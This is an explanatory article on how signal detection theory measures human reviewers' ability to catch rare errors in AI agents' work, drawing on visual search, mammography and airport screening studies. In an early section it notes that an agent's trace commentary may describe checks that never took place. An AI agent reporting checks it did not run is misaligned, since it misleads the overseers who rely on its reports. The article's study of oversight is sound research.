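# Rare errors and human review of AI agents: the low-prevalence effect and signal detection analysis

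## How is the catching of agent errors measured?

The low-prevalence effect, found in research on visual search, is that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, when those targets are rare. This seems to happen mostly because people become less willing to report a target, and much less because they become worse at seeing one. Psychologists measure the two separately with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence.

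People who check the work of AI agents may face the same difficulty. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. If agents get most tasks right, the people checking them are looking for something rare. Researchers who study this checking often plant errors so that they know the right answers, and they tend to plant many. Whether their results apply to workplaces where errors are rare depends partly on what they measure.

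### A finished task and four outcomes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm work with a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to find how much a family of two adults and two small children would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which three people noticed. In a later study, the same researchers told participants to imagine coming back to a task they had set earlier, showed them the output, and asked whether it was correct.

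The reviewer usually has a trace, a record of the agent's steps, as well as the answer. In Magentic-UI, the trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. Coding agents produce a similar record, which *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes as tool calls, their results, and a running commentary in ordinary language. A trace can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it is weak evidence that the work is sound, because the commentary may describe checks that never took place.

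When a reviewer must accept or reject the work, there are four possible outcomes, depending on the decision and whether the work contains an error. The target here is an error, so "yes" means "there is an error here".

| | Reviewer says "error" | Reviewer says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| The work contains an error | Hit | Miss |
| The work is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" comes from psychology and is awkward here, because a reviewer who rejects the idea that there is an error is accepting the work. False alarms and misses can have very different consequences. In pharmacies, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm about a pill may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong drug.

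The four counts give two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. Because the two rates have separate denominators, a change in prevalence (the share of all reviewed items that contain an error, or base rate) does not by itself change either rate. If H falls when errors become rare, the reviewer's behaviour has changed.

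### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does depend on prevalence. With p for prevalence,

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

When errors are rare, an employer who compares reviewers by accuracy can end up preferring one who catches no errors to one who catches most of them. If 1% of an agent's tasks contain an error, a reviewer who approves every task without reading it has an accuracy of 99%, with H and F both zero. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct tasks has an accuracy of about 95%.

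The opposite mistake is to test reviewers only on faulty work. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" to all of them. The score is perfect whether the participant remembers every face or remembers none and says yes out of habit. Wixted calls this error surprisingly common in the literature. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only faulty agent work.

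Reporting H and F together avoids both problems. But if one reviewer has both a higher hit rate and a higher false alarm rate than another, the two rates alone don't show which of them is better at telling wrong work from right work.

### Evidence and a cut-off

Signal detection theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Wixted traces this idea to Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century. A person who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will sometimes feel that the lighter one is heavier. Fechner attributed this to variation in the sensation itself from one trial to the next, not to guessing.

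Agent work produces the same kind of overlap. A correct answer can look doubtful, for instance because the agent took its figures from an unofficial website, and a wrong answer can look sound. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The amount of evidence of an error that each item gives the reviewer can be placed on a line from "nothing wrong here" to "certainly wrong". Correct items cluster around a low point on the line and faulty items around a higher one. The standard model assumes that both clusters have the bell shape of the normal distribution and the same width, so it is called the equal-variance model. The reviewer picks a cut-off on the line and says "error" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

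Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two piles, in units of their standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the piles coincide and the reviewer cannot tell wrong work from right. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the piles, in the same units. A positive c means that the reviewer wants a lot of evidence before saying "error" and so leans towards "fine", while a negative c means that the reviewer leans towards "error". Researchers call this leaning response bias.

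Nobody can observe the evidence inside a reviewer's head, but the positions of the piles and the cut-off can be calculated from H and F. The calculation uses the function z, where z(p) is the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A spreadsheet can calculate z for other proportions.

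Put the midpoint between the piles at zero. The faulty items then centre on +d′/2 and the correct items on −d′/2. The hit rate is the part of the faulty pile above the cut-off c, which gives z(H) = d′/2 − c. The false-alarm rate is the part of the correct pile above the same cut-off, so z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves the sensitivity, and adding them leaves the criterion:

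d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

### Two reviewers with the same eye

Suppose two people each review 200 finished tasks, 100 of which contain an error. Reviewer A flags 84 of the faulty tasks and 16 of the correct ones. Reviewer B flags 50 of the faulty tasks and 2 of the correct ones.

For A, z(0.84) = 0.99 and z(0.16) = −0.99, so d′ = 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 and c = −(0.99 − 0.99)/2 = 0. For B, z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.02) = −2.05, so d′ = 0 + 2.05 = 2.05 and c = −(0 − 2.05)/2, or about 1.03. The two values of d′ differ slightly because the example uses whole numbers of tasks. The reviewers are equally good at telling faulty work from correct work, but B needs about one standard deviation more evidence before objecting.

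| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 1.98 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 | 74% | 97.5% |
| Always "fine" | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined | 50% | 99% |

A's accuracy is ten percentage points higher than B's at 50% prevalence, but B's is more than thirteen points higher at 1%, even though neither reviewer has changed. Wixted gives the example of B's mirror image, a person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. This person also has a d′ of about 2 and an accuracy of 74% on an even mix, but a c of −1. As the cut-off moves from one end of the line to the other, the pairs of F and H trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). All three people are on the same curve.

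The formulas break down for a reviewer who never objects, because z(0) is infinite, but there are standard corrections for such extreme rates. Other versions of the model allow the evidence distributions to have unequal widths. Some researchers instead use simpler scores, such as H minus F, which are always finite. Wixted replies that every such score implies its own theory, usually one in which evidence is either present or absent with nothing in between. That is hard to believe, because people can report being 70% sure.

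Which reviewer an employer should prefer also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a missed error does great harm and a second look takes little effort, A is more valuable despite all the false alarms. Measuring d′ and c separately is useful because the two weaknesses call for different remedies. A reviewer with a low d′ cannot reliably tell errors from correct work, and better tools or more knowledge might help. A reviewer with a high c sees signs of trouble but lets them pass, so instructions or incentives may be enough.

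### What a flag is worth

Prevalence also decides how far anyone should believe a reviewer who says "error". The share of flags that are right, or the predictive value of a flag, is

p × H / [p × H + (1 − p) × F].

Take the diligent reviewer again, with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, and let 10,000 tasks go past at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed | Share of passed tasks that are wrong |
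|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 500 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 | 0.1% |

The reviewer's skill and leaning are the same in every row. At 50% prevalence almost every flag points to a real error, but at 1% more than five in six are false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by H/F, which is 18 here, so even odds become 18 to 1 and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. For half of the flags to be right at 1% prevalence, with the hit rate still at 90%, the reviewer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

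The column on passed tasks shows that at 1% prevalence, 0.1% of the tasks this careful reviewer approves are wrong, compared with 1% for a colleague who approves everything unread. A supervisor who spot-checks a few dozen approved tasks from each will probably find no errors in either set.

The calculation holds H and F fixed while prevalence changes. With real reviewers, H and F may change too, because a person whose objections keep turning out to be groundless has an obvious reason to object less. The best cut-off also depends on prevalence.

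### Applying the measures to human oversight

Researchers who evaluate AI assistance have mostly asked whether people perform better with it and whether they follow its advice at the right times. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) focus instead on error detection. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and that signal detection theory is a promising way to study this. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They argue that features of the task, the AI system and the person may affect both, and use people whose job is to detect unfairness as an example. Their case for the framework is theoretical, and they do not estimate the size of these effects.

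Before anyone can count hits and misses, someone has to choose a standard for what an error is. This requirement is easier to overlook when checking sums than when judging fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example that Langer and colleagues also use, in which a system selects job applicants. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three of the women and four of the men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the standard of the system's supplier. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If an overseer finds the gap too small to matter and approves the list, the decision is a miss by the supplier's standard but a correct rejection by the overseer's.

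Such cases are common in agents' work. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. One of them also had the agent look for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, saw that it had returned five out of six, and thought this was probably good enough. If the researcher scores that answer as an error but the participant does not regard it as one, the result counts as a miss and lowers the estimate of d′, even though the participant saw the fault.

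Detection is also only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a broader framework, defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. In this framework, error detection works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. d′ reflects the first two conditions jointly but does not measure the third. In signal detection terms, the three people who noticed the guessed youth price scored hits, but none of them arrived at the correct saving.

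Benk and Miller (2026) have since used both measures in an experiment on AI advice, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from a language model that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was strongly cautious at baseline (1.16), but was 0.19 lower among people who received a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also received an explanation, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. An evaluation by accuracy alone would have missed this shift. Participants who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the criterion.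 The participants were looking for themes, so the results do not directly measure how people catch errors by the AI. Benk and Miller also take Langer and colleagues to mean that an overseer should keep a stable criterion, which is a doubtful ideal if the prevalence of errors changes.

The same analysis works when the overseer is a language model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, and varied how much detail the accompanying trace gave about the checks supposedly made. All five models kept a hit rate between 99% and 100%. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% without a trace to 96% as the traces became more detailed, while in the two most advanced models it barely changed. A reviewer that caught every error but also rejected 96% of the correct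 recommendations would be right about 52% of the time on that even mix, and about 5% of the time if only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret the change as a shift of criterion towards rejection. That is plausible, but their task was so easy that the hit rate had no room to rise, and extra false alarms then also lower the calculated sensitivity.

Accuracy is still a common way to score overseers, even among advocates of the newer measures. Schlicker, Langer and colleagues tested 48 physicians and final-year medical students with an AI system that classified heart sounds. The system's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in later blocks. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) reports that the participants' own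 accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and that only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

If the target is an error by the AI, those two percentages measure different things. In the first block, nine out of ten recommendations were right, so the 81% mostly reflects how often people left correct advice alone. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the 58% is a hit rate and false alarms were impossible. A participant who contradicted the system every time would have scored 100% in that block. The prevalence of errors rose from 10% to 100% over the session, but always in the same order and with a visible malfunction added at the end, so the effect of rarity cannot be separated from the effects of the order and the malfunction.

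## How much more often do people miss rare targets?

Researchers can isolate the effect of rarity by showing people similar targets at different frequencies and keeping the rest of the task the same. Psychologists have done this mostly with visual search, in which a person searches a picture for a certain kind of object and reports whether it is there. The miss rate often doubles when targets become rare, and in the best-known experiment it quadrupled.

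Psychologists had known since the 1960s that people watching for brief signals, such as an odd tone in a series, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In these vigilance tasks, a signal can come and go while attention wanders. An X-ray of a suitcase, however, stays on the screen until the screener moves on, and the trace of an agent's work also stays available. It was therefore unclear whether rarity would still matter when people could look for as long as they wanted.

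### The first experiments

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the founding experiment in *Nature* as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers with no professional training looked for tools among other objects in images that imitated the clutter and overlapping shapes of an X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe (2016) recounts in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that false alarms became less common as misses became more common.

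These experiments need many trials. In the rarest condition, the volunteers searched 2,000 images, which at a prevalence of 1% contain only about 20 tools. (The lowest prevalence is 2% in Wolfe's later account but 1% in the original paper.) Most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers because radiologists, who may read thousands of cases in a year, can't read that many in an afternoon for an experiment.

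Wolfe's group then worked with the US Department of Homeland Security on simulated airport baggage searches. The volunteers again came from the general public and looked for guns and knives, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported an example that Wolfe gave in a talk, based on these laboratory experiments. A typical participant would miss about four of 20 armed bags in a stack of 40, but eight or nine if the same 20 were in a stack of 1,000. The miss rate would rise from about 20% to between 40% and 45%.

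Wolfe and colleagues reported the main series of baggage experiments in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). They called the problem stubborn because most remedies they tried had no effect.

### Airport screeners and radiologists

In a study published in 2013, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who had more training and more at stake than laboratory volunteers. The screeners searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in the first three blocks, compared with half in the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth block, but that block also added feedback, so prevalence may not explain the whole improvement.

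Miss rates from working airports are higher but harder to interpret. ABC News reported in 2015 that screeners had missed about 95% of the items in undercover tests at US airports. Those tests had no comparison in which weapons were common, so they don't show how many of the misses were due to rarity.

The study closest to real work, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), took place in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Half showed a cancer, and half came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The radiologists had consented to the study but did not know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final report calling it abnormal. The researchers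 added the cases so slowly that the prevalence of cancer in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, knowing they were in an experiment.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although this difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible in the images.

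The two settings differed in more than prevalence, and Evans and colleagues explain why this was unavoidable. If they had raised the prevalence in the clinic to 50%, or even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed immediately. At 1% prevalence in the laboratory, the radiologists would have had to read thousands of healthy cases. Evans and colleagues think motivation cannot explain the result, because doctors have more reason to try hard when the patients are real. But a flag in the clinic means that a woman is called back for more tests, while a flag in the laboratory has no consequences for anyone. That difference alone could make radiologists readier to flag a doubtful case in the laboratory.

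The four error rates also allow a rough calculation of sensitivity and criterion:

| Setting | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic, as expected from the low-prevalence effect, but sensitivity was also 0.42 lower. The clinic figures come from only 100 readings, because only one radiologist read each planted case. By a rough estimate, the difference in criterion is three times its standard error and the difference in sensitivity is one and a half times its standard error. The study is therefore good evidence that radiologists were less willing to report a cancer in the clinic, but it doesn't settle whether they were also slightly worse at telling cases with cancer from cases without.

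Wolfe notes that the 30% miss rate is within the 20% to 30% range other researchers have estimated for breast screening in general. He suggests that low prevalence might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. This is a large extrapolation from 50 cases. Evans and colleagues had also deliberately included cancers of varying difficulty, including some that the original reader of the mammogram had missed. Wolfe reports a similar effect among cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope to screen for cervical cancer.

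### The early result that found no effect

Radiology researchers had studied prevalence before Wolfe's group did, with mixed results. In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported in *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve. This result is compatible with the low-prevalence effect, because the area measures sensitivity across the whole curve and does not depend on which cut-off the reader uses. Reviewers A and B in the earlier example are on the same curve, so both have an area of about 0.92. If rarity made A as cautious as B, A's misses would triple but the area would stay the same.

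Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and, according to Evans and colleagues, found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in criterion. The original result was probably right about sensitivity, and later work on visual search mostly agrees with it. But it didn't show that radiologists would report the same cancers at every prevalence.

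### Kinds of target that almost never appear

Some kinds of target can be much rarer than targets overall. Mitroff and Biggs point out in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that about 0.5% of screening mammograms show a cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, a specific marker of possible cancer. To study targets this rare, they used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect X-rays of luggage.

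Players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted only 27% of these ultra-rare items, but 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff attributes this to players being very sensitive to how often each kind of target appears and giving low priority to the rarest ones.

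This gap is much larger than in the laboratory experiments, and no laboratory could easily collect as many searches. But the comparison is between different items, whereas Evans and colleagues compared the same cancers in two settings. Players also had less practice with the rarest items and may have been worse at recognising them. We cannot tell from hit rates alone whether players were worse at recognising these items or more reluctant to report them.

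Thirty kinds of item that each appear in just under 0.15% of bags could together appear in more than 4% of bags, so a reviewer who misses most of them can miss many items overall. Similarly, if an AI agent often makes small arithmetic mistakes but very rarely deletes the wrong file, its overall error rate might be a poor guide to how often a reviewer catches the deletions.

### The size of the shift

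Calculating how far the criterion moves requires correct-rejection rates as well as miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports hit rates and correct-rejection rates for 141 students at two levels of prevalence. The students looked for a T in displays of 24 symbols, where the other symbols were L shapes drawn to look somewhat like a T. The T appeared in 27 of 54 displays in one block and 27 of 270 in the other. Each student completed both blocks in random order, with 50 practice trials at the same prevalence before each block.

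The average hit rate was 58% when the T was common and 40% when it was rare. Correct rejections rose from 98% to 99.6%, so false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives:

| Prevalence | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 2% | 2.26 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 2.40 | 1.45 |

When the T was rare, the criterion rose by about 0.5 and sensitivity barely changed. If anything, the students were slightly better at telling the displays apart, even though they missed 60% of the Ts.

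The calculation uses group averages, and the false-alarm rates are so low that small differences in them matter. A rate of 0.4% is about one false alarm per student in the whole block. If students had averaged two, d′ at 10% prevalence would be 2.16, slightly lower than at 50%, and c would be 1.33, still a rise of about 0.4. The small increase in sensitivity is therefore not very reliable, but the rise in the criterion is fairly reliable.

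The students also took less time to decide that there was no T when it was rare (4.9 seconds on average) than when it was common (6.5 seconds). When they found a T, they took about 3.7 seconds in both blocks.

People varied widely in how many rare targets they found. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In Peltier and Becker's own study, performance with common targets was the best predictor of performance with rare ones, with a correlation of 0.67. A test with common targets can therefore help an employer identify good searchers, even if it overestimates the share of rare targets they will find.

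Converting hit rates with the function z also makes the experiments easier to compare, because the ratio between two miss rates depends heavily on how hard the task is. For example, the miss rate can quadruple if people miss 7% of common targets, but not if they already miss 42%. Since z(H) = d′/2 − c, the fall in z(H) equals the rise in the criterion if sensitivity stays the same.

| Search task | Change in prevalence | Change in miss rate | Ratio | Fall in z(H) |
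|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered images | 50% to 10% | 7% to 16% | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| Letter T among L shapes | 50% to 10% | 42% to 60% | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Weapons in simulated baggage | 50% to 2% | 20% to 40–45% | 2.0–2.3 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cancers in mammograms | 50% to 1% | 12% to 30% | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| Tools in cluttered images | 50% to 1% | 7% to 30% | 4.3 | 0.95 |

At 10% prevalence, the fall is almost the same in the searches for tools and for a letter T, although one ratio is much higher. At 1% or 2%, the fall is larger but varies more between tasks. The figure for mammograms may include some loss of sensitivity, so it probably overestimates the shift in criterion.

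If people who review agents behave like people searching pictures, a shift of half a unit in the criterion would noticeably change their results. If reviewer A's criterion rose from 0 to 0.5, A's hit rate would fall from 84% to 69% and A's false-alarm rate from 16% to 7%. In 10,000 tasks, 1,000 of them containing an error, A would miss about 150 more errors and raise about 830 fewer false alarms.

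### The pooled evidence

In July 2026, Caruso, Fox and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of these experiments so far, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They looked for studies that tested visual search at both low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%), and could calculate both sensitivity and criterion for 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Horowitz's 2017 meta-analysis, which had 37 comparisons from 13 publications, also attributed the effect to the criterion.

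Caruso and colleagues measured each difference with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value. The pooled result for the criterion, c, was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative value means that c was higher at low prevalence, so people needed more evidence to say "there is one" when targets were rare.

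Because g is measured against the spread of scores across people and c against the spread of the evidence within one person, a g of −1.80 does not mean that c rose by 1.80. If people's criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a g of −1.80 would correspond to a rise in c of 0.54, which is close to what Peltier and Becker's averages imply.

The pooled result for sensitivity was g = 0.13 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), where a positive value means people were better at telling targets from non-targets at medium prevalence. The interval includes zero, so the result is not reliable evidence of a change in either direction.

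A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect. Caruso and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals, which show where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, given how much studies differ from one another:

| Measure | Pooled g | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

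The prediction interval for the criterion is entirely below zero, so a new experiment should find people more reluctant to report rare targets, though the shift could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The interval for sensitivity is wide on both sides of zero, so some tasks may well make people worse at recognising rare targets, even though this does not happen on average. Caruso and colleagues think features of the tasks are a more likely cause of such differences than prevalence alone.

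The shift grew with the gap between the two prevalence levels, by about 0.54 in g for every additional ten percentage points. It was also larger when participants received feedback after every trial. The type of image and the time limit had no significant effect on it.

Caruso and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners). This fits with the hospital study and the test of new screeners, and it gives employers little reason to think that experience alone protects people from the effect. But it doesn't show that the two groups are equally affected, because a comparison of this kind can easily miss a moderate difference.

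### How far to trust the pooled figure

Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts than big ones. Caruso and colleagues used Egger's test, which checks for a relationship between effect size and standard error, and found a significant one for the criterion but not for sensitivity. One possible reason is publication bias, since small studies with unimpressive results are less likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a better explanation, and argue that missing studies would be unlikely to overturn so large an effect. The shift is probably real, but the test gives more reason to doubt its size, and −1.80 may well be too large an estimate of the average.

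Missing data are another weakness. Caruso and colleagues identified roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria but had enough data to analyse fewer than half. They also included only peer-reviewed studies in English. However, some of their choices made the estimate smaller. For example, when the same people took part in both conditions and the correlation between their scores was unknown, they treated the two sets of scores as independent.

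The meta-analysis does not include the 2013 mammography study, the test of new airport screeners, the data from the phone game, the original *Nature* experiment or Peltier and Becker's study. Those results are therefore separate evidence for the effect, and the problems with the pooled estimate do not affect them. They have other problems, especially the differences between clinic and laboratory in the mammography study.

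Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had between 2% and 5% targets. Few were below 1%, the range typical of cancer screening and airport security, and few were above 10%. The relationship between prevalence and criterion looked roughly linear, but Caruso and colleagues warn that it may not hold across the whole range. The experiments suggest that a reviewer's criterion would shift less when an agent gets one task in five wrong than when it gets 2% wrong, but there is much less data for estimating the difference.

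## Why do reviewers say "fine" more often when errors are rare?

A reviewer who knows that an agent seldom makes mistakes has a good reason to require more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory shows how much more, but people usually raise their criterion (the amount of evidence they require) by less than that. Besides having a higher criterion, people miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner and because they sometimes give the usual answer out of habit when they answer quickly.

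### The best cut-off

Suppose that a reviewer's evidence on one task falls at point x on the line, with zero at the midpoint between the two piles. In the equal-variance model, evidence at x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a faulty task as from a correct one. Before the reviewer looks at anything, the odds of an error are p/(1 − p). After looking, they are

p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x).

Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the task is the better choice if the odds of an error are greater than A/M. At the best cut-off, c, the two are equal, and taking logarithms gives

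ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(A/M)

c = ln β / d′

The reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under "error" as under "fine". *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives an equivalent formula in terms of the rewards for each outcome, and notes that prevalence and rewards have additive effects on the best criterion.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and with misses and false alarms equally costly, the results are:

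| Prevalence | ln β | Best c | H | F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 93% |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 99.05% |

At 1% prevalence, a reviewer who maximizes accuracy misses nine errors out of ten and is only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than one who approves everything unread.

Few employers would want this reviewer, because most think a missed error is worse than an unnecessary second look. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, ln(A/M) is −4.60, which exactly cancels the effect of 1% prevalence. The best criterion is then zero, as it would be if half the tasks contained errors and the two mistakes cost the same. In 10,000 tasks, a reviewer with this neutral criterion would catch 84 of the 100 errors and raise about 1,570 false alarms. The total cost of misses and false alarms would equal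 that of about 3,100 false alarms, compared with about 8,900 for the reviewer who maximises accuracy.

The formula divides by d′, so prevalence matters more when the evidence is poor. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 should still catch about half of the errors, while one with a d′ of 1 should almost never object. Better checking tools can therefore raise the hit rate both by making errors easier to tell from correct work and by making it reasonable to act on weaker signs.

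### How far people move

People generally shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (2019), participants looked for a target while the researchers varied its probability and the rewards. Participants shifted their criterion too little to maximize their gains, and the researchers predicted the shifts best by assuming that people weighted the probabilities and rewards subjectively. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports that criteria shifted by less than the ideal amount in each of five conditions, with about 200 people per condition.

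Visual search gives a more complicated picture. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had people look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and other objects. The error rates of the ten participants in the ordinary version of the task give these values:

| Prevalence | H | F | d′ | c | Best c for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 | 0 |
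| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 | 1.04 |

Between 50% and 2% prevalence, the criterion rose by 0.78, three quarters of the ideal rise of 1.04. But it was higher than the ideal at every level, even at 50%. The students who searched for a T among L shapes showed the same pattern. Their criterion rose by about 0.5 when the ideal rise was about 0.9, but it started at 0.93 instead of zero. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and because a false-alarm rate of 0.06% means less than one false alarm per person.

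People adjust too little to rarity, yet they still miss more targets than they would if they were maximising accuracy. One likely reason is that they never looked at some of the targets. These misses raise the calculated criterion regardless of how much evidence the person required to report a target.

The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The radiologists in the hospital study had a criterion of 0.16 at about 1% prevalence. The best criterion would have been about 3.4 if missing a cancer were only as bad as recalling a healthy woman, but 0.16 if it were about 80 times as bad. That ratio isn't absurd, so we can't say whether the radiologists were too ready or too reluctant to report a cancer without first deciding how much worse a miss is.

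### Two thresholds

In 2010, Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that a person searching for something uses two thresholds, a criterion for judging each suspicious item and a quitting threshold for ending the search. Caruso and colleagues describe this as a leading account of the low-prevalence effect.

For example, an agent might compare the prices of ten hotels but read the seventh hotel's price for the wrong weekend. The reviewer opens the trace and checks the hotels one at a time, comparing each price in the answer with the screenshot. If the evidence of an error passes the criterion, the reviewer says "error" and the review ends. Otherwise, the reviewer goes on to the next hotel. The urge to finish grows throughout the review, and when it reaches the quitting threshold, the reviewer says "fine".

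The wrong price can get through in two ways. The reviewer may reach the seventh hotel, notice that the price looks low, and decide that hotels sometimes have cheap weekends. This is a miss caused by the criterion. Or the reviewer may find that the first five prices are right and approve the whole comparison, which is a miss caused by quitting. According to Wolfe and Van Wert, low prevalence makes both more likely, because people want more evidence before they call an item an error and examine fewer items.

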